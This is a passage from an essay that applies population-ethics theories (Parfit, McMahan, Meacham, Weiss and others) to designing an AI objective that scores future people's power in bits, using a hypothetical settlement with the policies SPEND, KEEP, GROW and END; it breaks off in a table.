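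Even with a well-chosen level, this formula gives powerless people far more weight than powerful ones. With c at 8, a person with zero bits, who has no choice about anything, lowers the sum by 255/256, while even an extremely powerful person can raise it by at most 1/256. If more than one in 256 of the people born had zero bits, further births would lower the score no matter how much power the others had. Some people are born with very severe disabilities, so an AI using this score might oppose births in general.

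### Removing the incentive to influence births

A designer could stop the AI from using births to raise its score, instead of looking for the right number for absent people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a general method for such cases in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully, as a person's political beliefs may be. The AI scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action, so the score leaves out any effect the action has through that part.

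In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. An agent with a *path-specific objective* treats the person's position as delicate and calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. It gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path.

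This treatment seems natural for births. If SPEND is the default in the settlement, the AI assumes that the four successors under SPEND will be born whatever it does. Suppose they would have 10 bits each with the savings from KEEP or GROW, and 6 bits each if the present people used resources freely. KEEP and GROW then both score 7.42, while SPEND and END both score 3.98. The AI therefore has a reason to save for later people but no reason to encourage or prevent births.

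With this method, the AI is indifferent between KEEP and GROW, although the people who come to exist under GROW will have 6 bits each instead of 10. If saving were impossible, it would be as willing to choose END as SPEND. It would then have no objection to a policy that made everyone infertile as a side effect, although it would not be trying to end the settlement.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They demonstrate the danger with a simulated system that recommends articles. Removing its incentive to change users' preferences made those preferences drift more slowly. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see.

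The number of births is probably unstable in a similar way. Housing costs, working hours and access to education influence how many children people have, and an AI that runs a settlement affects all three. The identities of the people born are even less stable, but replacing one possible child with another does not by itself reduce how many people there are or how much power they have.

The method also depends on which default the designer chooses: a trusted policy, a forecast of how the delicate part usually develops, or the delicate part's present state. Suppose the delicate part is the list of everyone born so far. Freezing that list means assuming that nobody else will be born, so SPEND and END score 10 while KEEP and GROW score 9. The AI would then use up the resources. A forecast of births made independently of the AI's choices would be better, but it would have to come from a model.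 Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single step.

Deaths need different treatment, because if the designer classed them as delicate along with births, the AI would lose its reason to keep people alive. It would be safer to keep people who die early in the relevant set, count them at zero bits, and apply the path-specific method only to births. The designer would still need a separate limit on how far the AI's policies may push the number of births above or below the forecast, because the score would not register that change.

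## Counting coming into existence as a gain

An objective that keeps births out of its score treats a new person as neither a gain nor a loss. In his last paper, Parfit argues instead that coming to exist with a life worth living is good for the person and makes the outcome better, just as other benefits do. He submitted the paper the day before he died and regarded it as unfinished, so some of its main steps are only sketches.

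In the paper, Parfit calls it "a bad mistake" to have answered the non-identity problem with impersonal principles such as Q. Many people reject such principles because they think this part of morality should be about what is good or bad for people. Parfit came to think that they could keep this conviction and still condemn depletion.

### Good for someone without being better for them

*Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (McMahan, 2012) distinguishes "good for" from "better for". Existing can't be better for Ada, one of the later people in the settlement, than never existing, because then never existing would have been worse for her, and nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. But her life can be good for her if the good in it outweighs the bad. In that case, McMahan calls causing her to exist an *existential benefit*. If the bad outweighs the good, causing her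 to exist is an *existential harm*.

Many philosophers object that a benefit has to leave you better off than you would otherwise have been. Ada would not have been worse off if she had never existed, so, they argue, creating her cannot have benefited her. Parfit rejects the first step. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship is good because of what it is like, not because of that comparison. He agrees that nobody misses out if Ada never exists, but if she does exist, an actual person has received something good.

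Parfit draws a parallel with death. Someone who has died is not in a bad state, because they are not in any state, yet killing them harmed them if the rest of their life would have been good. So we can explain some harms without comparing two states of the same person. Parfit accepts that the parallel is limited, because being killed can be bad for someone but never existing cannot.

His contrast between weightlifters and sports teams helps apply the argument to power. How good a weightlifter is depends only on what they can lift, while how good a team is depends on its results against other teams. Power in bits is like lifting, because Ada has 6 bits whatever anyone else has and whatever would have happened under another policy. An AI could therefore measure what she receives without comparing outcomes. A wide person-affecting term needs the further assumption that those 6 bits are good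 for her.

### The Weak Narrow Principle and the Wide Principle

Parfit compares two principles:

- The *Weak Narrow Principle*: an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people.
- The *Wide Principle*: an outcome is in one way worse if it is less good for people, because it benefits people less than the other outcome would have benefited people.

The words "in one way" allow for other considerations, so the Weak Narrow Principle doesn't imply that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

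The two principles agree when the same people exist in both outcomes, but they disagree about SPEND and KEEP. Under the Weak Narrow Principle, only the loss to the four present people matters, and it counts against KEEP because each of them has one bit less under it. Under the Wide Principle, it also matters that KEEP gives its later people 10 bits each, while SPEND gives a different four people 6 bits each, so KEEP benefits people more even after we subtract what the present people lose.

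One of Parfit's cases shows what the Weak Narrow Principle can imply. Each number is the age a person lives to, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | – | – |
| E | – | 60 | 25 | – |
| F | – | – | 30 | 10 |

If nothing else matters, the Weak Narrow Principle ranks E above D, because Kate lives ten years longer and E is worse for nobody. It ranks F above E because Ruth lives five years longer. But the total years of life fall from 120 in D to 85 in E and 40 in F. An AI that applied the principle to one decision at a time would move from D to E and then to F, and count each step as an improvement.

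### When the wide view gives the same ranking as a total

A simple empowerment term based on the Wide Principle adds up what each person receives:

wide score = sum of (I(h) − z) over every person h who ever exists

Here z is the *zero point*, the level of power at which existing is neither a benefit nor a harm. If z is 0, the score is the impersonal total. Comparing SPEND and KEEP person by person gives the same result as comparing their totals. Under KEEP, later people receive 16 more bits and present people receive 4 fewer, for a net gain of 12.

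The rankings match as long as an existential bit counts as much as any other and people who never exist contribute nothing. An AI with this term would behave exactly like an AI with an impersonal total. But the impersonal view justifies choosing KEEP because it contains more power, while the wide view justifies it because it would do more good for people.

The reason to choose KEEP therefore has beneficiaries only if the AI acts on it, in which case four later people can be glad that it did. If the AI follows SPEND, those four never exist, and Parfit accepts that we cannot owe anything to people who never exist. The wide view therefore gives the AI a reason to benefit someone, but not an obligation to them that it could violate by choosing SPEND.

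Parfit thinks any solution must give weight to merely possible people. Suppose any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that kills at forty. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most people think Sarah may have a child but Clare should wait. Yet if Clare does not wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. Clare's choice must therefore be wrong because she could have given a greater benefit to another child.

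Whether such benefits should count in full is a separate question, and *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* argues that they should not. It holds that we have only a weak, impersonal reason to create an extra life, but both impersonal and person-directed reasons to help someone who already exists. A designer could reflect this by multiplying each existential bit by a weight w below 1. KEEP then beats SPEND if 16w > 4, meaning that an existential bit counts for more than a quarter as much as an ordinary one.

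McMahan arrives at a discount by comparing three acts, each of which adds twenty years of life:

- creating a person who will live to 80 instead of a different person who would live to 60
- enabling a future person, who will exist anyway, to live to 80 instead of 60
- enabling a person alive now to live to 80 instead of 60

Creating the longer-lived person seems as good as helping the future person, and helping the future person seems as good as helping the present one. This implies that creating the longer-lived person is as good as helping the present person, which many people would deny. McMahan suggests that creating the longer-lived person is less good than it seems. A future person who dies at 60 may think bitterly that another choice would have given them twenty more years, but nobody can have that thought if we instead create the shorter-lived person.

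Parfit objects that discounting can produce a circular ranking. In outcome A, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80. In B, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60. In C, Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80. B gives Tom twenty more years than A does, while A's only advantage is that Dick lives twenty years longer than Harry does in B. That advantage is existential, so it counts for less, and B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Without the discount, all three are equally good, which seems right, because each contains one person who lives to 60 and one who lives to 80.

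The settlement avoids such circles because no later person exists under more than one policy. A real AI would sometimes choose between policies with overlapping populations, and a discounted term could then leave it with no best option.

### Benefits to all and benefits to each

Because the simple wide score can match a total, it can also imply the repugnant conclusion, which is why Parfit at first rejected the wide view. His 2017 solution is the *Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*. On this principle, an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater sum of benefits, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. One person at a welfare level of 100 and ten people at level 10 receive the same sum, but the first outcome is better because it benefits each person more.

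The present people fare the same under KEEP and GROW, so only the later people matter to that comparison. GROW gives its later people 96 bits in total, or 6 each, while KEEP gives its later people 40 in total, or 10 each. GROW is therefore better by the half of the principle that concerns total benefit, and KEEP is better by the half that concerns benefit per person. Parfit doesn't specify exactly how to weigh the two. He says only that a much greater benefit of one kind can outweigh a slightly greater benefit of the other.

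*On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* (Masny, 2019) proposes comparing the ratios. GROW gives later people 2.4 times as much in total, while KEEP gives each of them about 1.7 times as much, so GROW is better. A designer who cares more about benefits to each person could square the second ratio, which raises it to about 2.8 and makes KEEP better.

The conflict also depends on the logarithmic scale. If we count assured goals directly, KEEP is better than GROW both in total and per person, since later people have 4,096 in total and 1,024 each under KEEP, but 1,024 in total and 64 each under GROW. The comparison with SPEND does not depend on the scale, because KEEP gives later people more in total and per person on either one.

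END raises a different problem because its benefit to each later person is undefined. Masny suggests that when one half of the principle can't be used to compare two outcomes, the other half should be used instead. END then ranks last by total bits, whereas it ranks first on Heitzig and Potham's population score.

Parfit tests the dual principle on a choice between a million people at level 1,000 and a hundred billion at level 1. The larger population receives a hundred times as much in total, but each person receives a thousandth as much. He thinks the second fact matters more, so he judges the smaller population better.

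Masny replies that this only postpones the repugnant conclusion. With ten trillion people at level 1, the sum is 10,000 times as great, while each person still receives a thousandth as much. If the larger ratio decides which outcome is better, the huge population is better. For power, if we measure the benefit to each person by the average, it takes 883 people with one bit each to outrank KEEP, compared with 85 under a simple total.

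A limit on how far larger numbers of people can compensate for worse lives leads to another circular ranking. Suppose no increase in the sum of benefits can make up for a more than tenfold fall in each person's benefits. Masny compares a thousand people at level 100, a million at level 10 and a billion at level 1. Each step cuts individual benefits tenfold and multiplies the sum by a hundred, so each step is an improvement. But the first outcome is better than the last, because individual benefits fall a hundredfold between them, which exceeds the limit. Parfit insists that rankings of outcomes cannot be circular. He also grants that his principle does not rule out other arguments for the repugnant conclusion, and that blocking them would require a further belief about great losses in the quality of life.

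Using the average has its own drawback. Under Masny's ratio rule, adding a person improves an outcome only if that person has more than about half the existing average. For KEEP, the threshold is 5.1 bits. An AI following this rule would choose to add one person with zero bits over four people with 2 bits each, because the four would lower the average more. This is another form of the sadistic conclusion, which Masny derives for welfare.

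### The procreation asymmetry

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer calls the common pair of beliefs that we must not create miserable people but need not create happy ones the *procreation asymmetry*. It is difficult to hold both beliefs if coming into existence can benefit a person.

McMahan argues in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* that if creating a miserable person is wrong because it is bad for them, even though they would not otherwise have been better off, then creating a well-off person seems to be good for them in the same way. Anyone who denies that this is a reason to create the well-off person has to explain the difference.

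The philosopher David Benatar argues that the absence of something good is bad only if it deprives somebody, and someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything. He concludes that the good in a life gives us no reason to create that life and cannot make up for the harm in it. Since every life contains some harm, he thinks creating people is bad unless it helps others enough.

McMahan answers with a choice between two couples, only one of which can have birth control. One couple's child would live for two years in unremitting pain. The other couple's child would live happily for more than eighty years but would suffer slightly more in total. If the good in a life never makes up for the harm, we should give the birth control to the second couple, which is very hard to believe.

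He infers that good things have *cancelling weight*, meaning they can offset harms in the same life. This is separate from *reason-giving weight*, their weight as reasons to create the person. On the common view, they have full cancelling weight but no reason-giving weight, so having a child is usually permissible but never required for the child's sake.

McMahan finds this combination unstable. Most people agree that if you are going to create someone, you have a reason to create a person who would live to 80 rather than one who would live to 60. It would be strange if deciding on a whim to create someone gave you that reason. The philosopher Jonathan Glover pointed out that picking the best apples does not commit you to picking as many as possible. McMahan replies that if you had no reason to pick apples, you would have no reason to pick better ones.

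Parfit replies that the point about deprivation applies equally to suffering. If a miserable person never exists, nobody enjoys the relief, yet we still count the misery as bad, so we cannot demand a comparison only when the life is good. He allows that our reasons not to harm may be stronger than our reasons to benefit, but only as a matter of degree. In a response to Christopher Belshaw, McMahan also defends a weaker asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create well-off people and a stronger reason not to create people who are equally badly off.

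This weaker version seems the most defensible because it preserves the special importance of avoiding misery without implying that the end of humanity matters only to its last members.

### Why power has no existential harms

An objective that counts only power reverses the asymmetry. Individual power never falls below zero, so with a zero point of 0, creating a person who has any choice at all counts as a gain, and creating a person never counts as a harm. The AI has a reason to create someone with 6 bits of power who will be in constant pain. It has no reason to avoid creating someone in constant pain who has no choices, because that person adds zero.

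Allowing negative power would not help. Heitzig and Potham's formula can produce negative values if some states of the world satisfy no goal on the list, but a negative value means that chance controls the outcome, not that the person's life is bad. A prisoner who is certain to suffer whatever they do would have zero bits of power, while a contented person whose pleasant days depend on a lottery could have −2. The formula's derivation also assumes that every state satisfies some goal.

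A designer could instead add a welfare condition. The AI would count a new person's bits as a benefit only if their life was worth living, and would otherwise count their existence as a harm. The size of that harm has to depend on the person's welfare. If the AI subtracted the person's bits, a person in agony with 10 bits would count as a worse outcome than a person in agony with none, even though the person with 10 bits might be able to end the agony. A fixed penalty would treat a life just barely not worth living the same as a life of constant torment.

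The condition should apply only to decisions about creating people. If it also covered people already alive, the AI could raise its score by ending any life that fell below the line. Even with this limit, the condition requires a judgement about welfare, which designers hoped to avoid by measuring power. But it requires less judgement than a full welfare objective, because the AI can ignore differences among lives that are worth living.

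The other remedy is to raise the zero point. With z at 8, the wide score becomes the critical-level score, and each later person counts as a gain of 2 bits under KEEP and a loss of 2 bits under SPEND or GROW. The table compares the remedies for four possible new people.

| New person | Bits alone | Zero point of 8 | Welfare condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, 10 bits | +10 | +2 | +10 |
| Content, 6 bits | +6 | −2 | +6 |
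| In agony, 10 bits | +10 | +2 | harm, set by welfare |
| In agony, 0 bits | 0 | −8 | harm, set by welfare |

The higher zero point gives the wrong answer in the two middle rows. It treats existence as a harm to a contented person with 64 assured goals and as a benefit to someone in agony with 1,024. A designer might still want it, to stop an AI from creating many people with little power. But the designer would have to defend it on the impersonal ground that a world with such people in it is worse, because a zero point of 8 does not make Ada's life bad for her if she is glad to be alive.

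## Comparing generations, roles and counterparts instead of individuals

The most natural objection to SPEND is that it leaves the next generation with less power than it would have had under KEEP. Impersonal and wide person-affecting views replace this objection with one about how much power an outcome contains or how much it benefits people. Other writers try to defend the natural objection. They compare the two outcomes for whoever fills a role, for a generation as a group, or for a person and their nearest equivalent in the other outcome.

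### Harm to whoever fills a role

Different people can fit the description "the next generation." Philosophers call a reading of such a description *de re* if it refers to the particular people who fit it, and *de dicto* if it refers to whoever fits it. A bodyguard's duty to protect the president is *de dicto*, because after an election brings in a new president, the bodyguard must protect that person instead.

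SPEND is worse than KEEP for the next generation de dicto, since its members have 6 bits each instead of 10, but it is not worse for any of them de re. Parfit considered the de dicto reading and thought it proved little. He compared it to a general who always ends up on the winning side by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, which shows no military skill. *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem* (Harrington, 2022) repeats a joke about a woman who keeps her husband young almost forever by getting a new one every five years.

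In *Voices From Another World* (2007), the philosopher Caspar Hare replies that making things better de dicto sometimes does matter. In one example that Harrington quotes, a state safety officer named Tess makes people wear seat belts. A year later, injuries in car accidents are less severe. But stopping to fasten a belt changes when each car reaches each junction, so the rule also changes who has an accident. That year's victims could complain that they would have been unhurt without the rule. Tess still seems to have done her job well, because their injuries are less severe than those other people would have suffered without it.

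Hare thinks such a duty exists when an agent has a special responsibility for people who fit a description and the agent's own choice determines who those people are. Parents meet both conditions when they decide when to conceive. Nobody has a similar responsibility for the health of "my newest friend", so it isn't wrong to befriend someone with cancer. An AI in charge of a settlement's resources resembles Tess. If its job includes looking after whoever lives there next, it has a reason to choose KEEP.

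According to Harrington, Valentina Urbanek objects that Tess owes her duty to drivers. Seat belts reduce each driver's risk of dying in an accident, which benefits particular people, so we can explain Tess's success without a de dicto duty. The objection weakens the analogy with the settlement, where the later people do not yet exist. To find a group whose risks the AI could reduce, we would have to count everyone who might be born, as Roberts's argument from probability does.

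As in the joke about the husband, an AI told to increase the power of "the residents" could succeed by expelling weak residents and admitting powerful ones. A safer design would use the de dicto reading only for people not yet conceived and count everyone already alive as an individual.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Jeffrey Reiman defends a similar verdict in *Being Fair to Future People* (2007). He adapts the philosopher John Rawls's *original position*, an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice from behind a *veil of ignorance*. Behind the veil, people do not know their personal identity, age, gender, abilities or generation (Hoffmann 2019, *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*).

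Suppose someone behind the veil knows only that they will be one of the four later people in the settlement. They would choose KEEP, which gives them 10 bits instead of 6. They would have no reason to prefer SPEND for letting them exist, because they do not know which person they are. Hoffmann describes this as considering the "type" of person affected instead of the individual "token". He concludes that Parfit's 14-year-old mother wronged her child by not fulfilling the child's right to normal functioning.

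The veil works less well when the number of people can change. Rawls considered an original position that included everyone who ever lives, but *Justice and Future Generations* reports that he thought this stretched fantasy too far. He instead imagined people entering it at one time without knowing which generation they belong to. In both versions, the people know that they exist. If they could turn out to be anyone in the settlement, they would do best under END, where everyone has 12 bits. To avoid this result, we would have to tell them that they might never exist. They would then have to compare having 10 bits with never existing, which the veil does not help them do.

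### A right held by a generation

The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss assigns the claim to the generation itself. Her *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) argues that each generation holds the earth in trust for later ones and should conserve its options, its quality and people's access to it. Conserving options means preserving a diverse base of natural and cultural resources, so that later people can solve their own problems and pursue their own values. This is close to what an intergenerational term is meant to protect.

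Weiss answers Parfit by assigning these rights to generations rather than individuals. The rights exist regardless of how many people are in each generation or who they are, and a representative can defend them before those people are born. On this account, SPEND can deprive the next generation of what it is owed even though none of its members could have had more.

The answer depends on what makes a generation the same group under both policies. If a generation is defined by its members, SPEND and KEEP produce two different generations and the non-identity problem returns. If it is whoever lives during a certain period, Weiss's answer relies on a role, as Hare's does. A designer could instead protect a group that already exists, such as the settlement as a continuing community. A community can survive a complete change of members, so SPEND can make it worse off. Protecting the community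 also gives a reason against END, which destroys it.

A designer would still have to decide how to measure a group's options. GROW gives later people more bits in total than KEEP does, but fewer per person. Weiss's principle of access suggests that measuring the total is not enough, because a community could have a rich stock of resources that few of its members can use.

### Matching people across outcomes

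Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, keeps individuals but changes how we identify them across outcomes. The starting point is the philosopher David Lewis's *counterpart theory*. On this theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if someone in another possible world is a plumber and resembles Bob closely enough to be his counterpart. Which resemblances matter depends on the conversation. Meacham thinks that moral verdicts should not vary in this way, and so proposes fixed rules for matching the people in one outcome with the people in another:

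- *One-to-one*: nobody has more than one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share a counterpart.
- *Before-choice match*: anyone who exists before the choice has a counterpart with exactly the same history up to that point. In practice, this matches existing people with themselves.
- *Saturation*: as many people as possible have counterparts.
- *Minimisation*: among the matchings that satisfy the other rules, we use one that gives the first outcome the lowest harm.

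A person's *peak* is the highest level of welfare that they or any of their counterparts have under any available option. If a person has no counterpart under some option, we enter zero for that option. An option's harm is the total amount by which the people in it fall below their peaks:

harm of option a = sum of (peak of h − level of h in a) over every person h who exists in a

An option is permissible if no other option does less harm. An AI could apply these rules to power as follows.

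1. Take one option, a, and match everyone already alive with themselves in every other option.
2. Rank the later people in a from most to least powerful, and do the same for each other option.
3. If another option has more later people than a, remove its most powerful ones until the numbers are equal.
4. Match the first person on a's list with the first on the other list, the second with the second, and so on. If the other list is shorter, the least powerful people in a have no counterpart there.
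5. Find each person's peak and add up the shortfalls.
6. Repeat for every option and choose one with the lowest total.

The ranking is a shortcut that Meacham does not use. It gives a matching with the lowest harm because no level of power is below zero, and the AI doesn't have to try every possible pairing. It also reproduces the paper's results. In one example, the choice is between ten people at welfare level 100 and a much larger population at level 1. The first option does no harm, and the second does 10 × 99 = 990 units of harm.

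The settlement's four options give these results, in bits.

| Option | Shortfall of present people | Shortfall of later people | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| END | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| SPEND | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| GROW | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Each present person has a peak of 12 bits, so KEEP and GROW leave each of them one bit short. The four later people under SPEND have counterparts with 10 bits under KEEP, so each falls 4 bits short. Under GROW, only four of the sixteen later people can have counterparts under KEEP. The other twelve have 6 bits, which is their peak, so they add no harm.

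KEEP therefore ranks above SPEND, and the AI has no reason to create extra people. But END does the least harm, so KEEP ranks first only if END is unavailable.

### Why a better option can favour having no successors

If SPEND and END are the only options, neither does any harm and the AI may choose either. Adding KEEP raises SPEND's harm to 16 bits. KEEP itself does 4 bits of harm to the present people, so END becomes the only permissible option, and discovering a way to give later people more power has given the AI a reason to have no later people.

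Meacham discusses a welfare case with the same structure. An agent can create nobody, two people at levels 5 and 10, or two people at levels 6 and 9. Creating either pair does one unit of harm, so the agent must create nobody. Meacham thinks this seems strange because we assume that adding an option should not change how the others compare, a principle called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

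The case against that principle comes from three judgements about the following populations:

- A: ten people at level 10
- B: ten people at level 10 and ten more at level 5
- C: twenty people at level 9

In a choice between A and B, both seem permissible. C seems better than B because people in C are better off on average, and A seems better than C because its members have better lives. Meacham proves that anyone who accepts all three judgements, and thinks that every choice has at least one permissible option, must reject independence. This is a good reason to accept some violations of independence, but it doesn't show that this particular violation is acceptable.

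Critics have argued that similar views require humanity to die out, because a few future people would be miserable and the happy ones would not count in favour of continuing. Meacham replies that our reactions to extinction also reflect other concerns, such as what existing people want, and that deciding not to have children could do as much harm as deciding to have them. These replies help less in the settlement, where nobody would be miserable and END ranks above KEEP only because each present person loses one bit under KEEP.

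In practice, END would probably reduce the present people's power too, since they would grow old with no younger people to work or care for them. If END left each of them with fewer than 11 bits, KEEP would do the least harm. But if KEEP didn't reduce the present people's power and END still left them with 12 bits, the two would only tie.

A designer who forbids END would also need a separate limit on how far the population may shrink. Suppose another policy leaves the present people with 12 bits each and produces a single successor with 10. Nobody falls below their peak, so this policy does no harm and beats KEEP.

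### When roles do not line up

Real generations overlap because people are born every year, so any boundary between them is partly arbitrary. An AI that compares averages could exploit this. Suppose the next generation would contain four people with 10 bits of power and four with 6, an average of 8, and the one after it would contain four people with 4 bits. If the AI delays the births of the four people with 6 bits by a few years, they may count as part of the later generation. The next generation's average then rises to 10 and the later one's rises from 4 to 5, although the same number of people have each level of power as before.

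Meacham's rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on when future people live. If two outcomes have the same number of people at the same level of welfare, the rules treat both outcomes alike, even if everyone lives at the same time in the first and one after another in the second.

Differences in population size cause more trouble. Suppose the AI can choose only between SPEND and a larger version of KEEP that adds four later people with 6 bits each. The rule of minimisation matches SPEND's later people with these four instead of the four who have 10 bits. SPEND then does no harm, while the larger version of KEEP still does a harm of 4, because SPEND would give the present people one more bit each. Adding four people who are no worse off than SPEND's successors therefore reverses the verdict.

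Unmatched people can also have very little power without adding to the harm. If KEEP produced a thousand people with zero bits in addition to its four later people with 10 bits, its harm would still be 4. In the welfare version, anyone whose life is not worth living falls below zero and adds to the harm, a safeguard that the power version lacks.

Meacham assumes that we already know who counts morally, which raises a further problem when a policy creates new kinds of people. Suppose a policy produces four human successors with 6 bits each and four digital people, minds that run on computers, with 12 bits each. If the digital people do not count, the human successors add 16 bits of harm compared with KEEP's later people. If the digital people do count, they become the counterparts of KEEP's successors, and the harm to later people falls to zero, even though the human successors still have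 6 bits each.

Even when all the later people are human, the roles they fill may differ from one policy to another. One policy might replace farming with work that does not exist today, so an AI could not compare "the farmers" under that policy with the farmers under another. A broad role such as "member of the next generation" avoids this problem but hides differences between the people who fill it. The designer could give more weight to the least powerful members, but the role does not determine how much.

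### Whether harm to a role explains a wrong

Parfit objects mainly that the de dicto reading does not explain what is wrong with the act. Before the 14-year-old girl conceives, we can say that having a child now would be worse for "her child". Once the child is born, those words naturally refer to that particular child, and the decision was not worse for him. The claim about whichever child she might have had relies on a new moral principle, which needs its own justification.

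The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an *explanatory gap*, and it also affects views that use counterparts. Suppose we tell Ada, who has 6 bits under SPEND, that the AI harmed her because her counterpart would have had 10 under KEEP. She could reply that those 10 bits would have belonged to someone else. The philosopher David Wasserman says a child's unavoidable disadvantage may be "a perfectly acceptable price to pay" for a life the child could not otherwise have had. Ada could think the same about having less power.

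Meacham replies that we already match people this way when we make moral judgements, which is why our first reaction is that the girl's decision is worse for her child. This may explain the reaction, but it doesn't show that it is correct. Meacham also concedes that some people may call the view only "person-affecting-ish". Those who reject counterpart theory could still use the calculation but would have less reason to trust it.

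Rahul Kumar tries to explain the wrong without claiming that anyone is worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks what people in a type of position could legitimately expect from others, and says that an agent who ignores those expectations wrongs whoever comes to occupy the position. Ada could then say that the AI failed to show the concern it owed to its successors, even if this left her no worse off. But the encyclopedia raises the case of a child who suffers side effects from an infertility treatment. People generally have reason to object to such side effects, yet it is unclear that the treatment wrongs a child who could not have existed without it.

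The philosopher Tim Mulgan offers a more practical reply. He proposes that we judge acts by the moral code that would produce the most welfare if most people adopted it. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks this code would include two mistaken beliefs: that the same people will exist whatever we choose, and that an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone. These beliefs are easy to teach and their errors cancel out, so people who hold both will conserve resources. Hoffmann quotes Parfit as tempted to "suppress the argument" about identity, to keep people from caring less about the distant future.

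A programmer who lists the successors as persons 5 to 8 under both SPEND and KEEP builds the same two mistakes into an AI. The AI still reaches the right verdict on the choice between SPEND and KEEP. But the program has no correct way to pick four of GROW's sixteen successors as persons 5 to 8, or to fill in entries for them under END.

The explanatory gap matters less for an AI objective than for a theory of wrongdoing, because an objective can rank SPEND below KEEP without identifying a victim. An anonymous score can already do this without roles, so the stronger case for roles is that they assign responsibility. People can make an AI answerable for whoever lives next, as Tess is answerable for whoever has an accident. The AI then has a duty to consider the next generation when choosing between SPEND and KEEP, although this does not settle how large that generation should be.

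## Owing a minimum of power to whoever comes to exist

Ada has 6 bits of power. If everyone who comes to exist has a claim to at least 8, then the AI failed to meet her claim when it chose SPEND, even though she could never have had more. We can state this complaint without mentioning a counterpart or anyone else who might have filled her role. It is valid only if an act can wrong or harm people without making them worse off.

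### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

In a well-known example that the philosopher James Woodward gave in 1986, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black. The plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him. Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, adds the case of factory owners who pay poor workers an unfair wage for dangerous work. The owners wrong the workers even if they have no better job available.

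The airline could have respected Smith's right, but nobody could have given Ada 8 bits. Woodward compares creating someone in her position to making a promise you know you cannot keep, which is wrong because you could have avoided making it. David Archard's *Wrongful Life* (2004) argues similarly that we violate a child's right to something if we knowingly and avoidably put her in a position where she cannot enjoy it, and that we do this if we create her knowing that she never will.

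Heyd objects that we owe duties only to identifiable people, and no future child is identifiable yet. Magnusson replies that Smith held his right as a citizen, not as the product of a particular egg and sperm, and that the airline would have wronged any other black customer in the same way.

Another objection is that people who do not exist have no rights. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a man who hides a bomb in a kindergarten with a timer set for six years. The five-year-olds it kills were not born when he planted it, but their right not to be killed was a reason not to plant it. Those children would have existed anyway, whereas Ada's existence depends on what the AI chooses. Magnusson therefore holds that Ada will have the right if she comes to exist, and that creating her where nobody can fulfil it will wrong her.

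Some critics suspect that philosophers invented this right to solve the puzzle. Magnusson answers that it follows from rights that children have once they are born. If every child has a right to food, shelter, health, safety from abuse and adequate care, then every child has a right to be born where these are available. This answer is convincing for such basic interests but less so for 8 bits of power, because nobody has established that people alive now have a right to that much.

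### Harm without a loss

Other philosophers think that Ada is harmed as well as wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Seana Shiffrin, in which a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift hits you on the head. The bar harms you even though you end up richer. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, makes the same claim about a surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove an appendix. The surgeon harms the patient, but permissibly, because the patient would otherwise suffer more and die.

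Harman holds that an act harms people if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without the act. Suppose we adopt a convenient policy on radioactive waste that will cause deformed babies and early deaths among people who owe their existence to the policy. They also owe it every good thing in their lives, but a safer policy would give other people similar benefits without the injuries. Harman concludes that neither the benefits nor our convenience can justify the harm.

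Having only 64 assured goals is not an injury, so it is not on Harman's list. Harman also suggests a more general test of whether a state is worse than life in a healthy body. A designer could use a normal level of power as the baseline instead of a healthy body. Rivera-López similarly proposes that creating someone harms them if their life falls below "some normal threshold of quality of life". Meyer instead discusses claims that future people will have, which we might define by a sufficient level or by equality.

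The encyclopedia raises the obvious question of what counts as normal in such proposals. If "normal" means normal for one's own generation, SPEND harms nobody, because everyone born after it has 6 bits. The designer would have to fix the standard before the AI chooses.

How the AI brings about the low power may also matter. Hanser's *Harming and Procreating* considers an account on which we harm someone by standing in an appropriate relation to a harm they suffer. This can explain why a risky energy policy harms the people it later exposes to radiation. It is less clear that parents harm a disabled child by conceiving it when they could have conceived a different child. SPEND is like the energy policy, because using up the settlement's resources leaves Ada with few options. Encouraging very early parenthood would be more like the parents' choice. Harman sees no important difference, because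 we can have a reason not to act even when the bad result depends on a condition that is not our fault.

### The shortfall term

A designer can turn the claim to a minimum into an intergenerational term by adding up how far people fall below it:

shortfall of option a = sum of max(0, τ − I(h, a)) over every person h who exists in a

Here τ (tau) is the minimum power, in bits, and the AI prefers the option with the lowest total. The sum covers only people who exist under the option, because a person has a claim to the minimum only if they exist. With τ set to 8, the settlement's options compare as follows:

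| Option | People below 8 bits | Shortfall of each | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEND | 4 | 2 bits | 8 |
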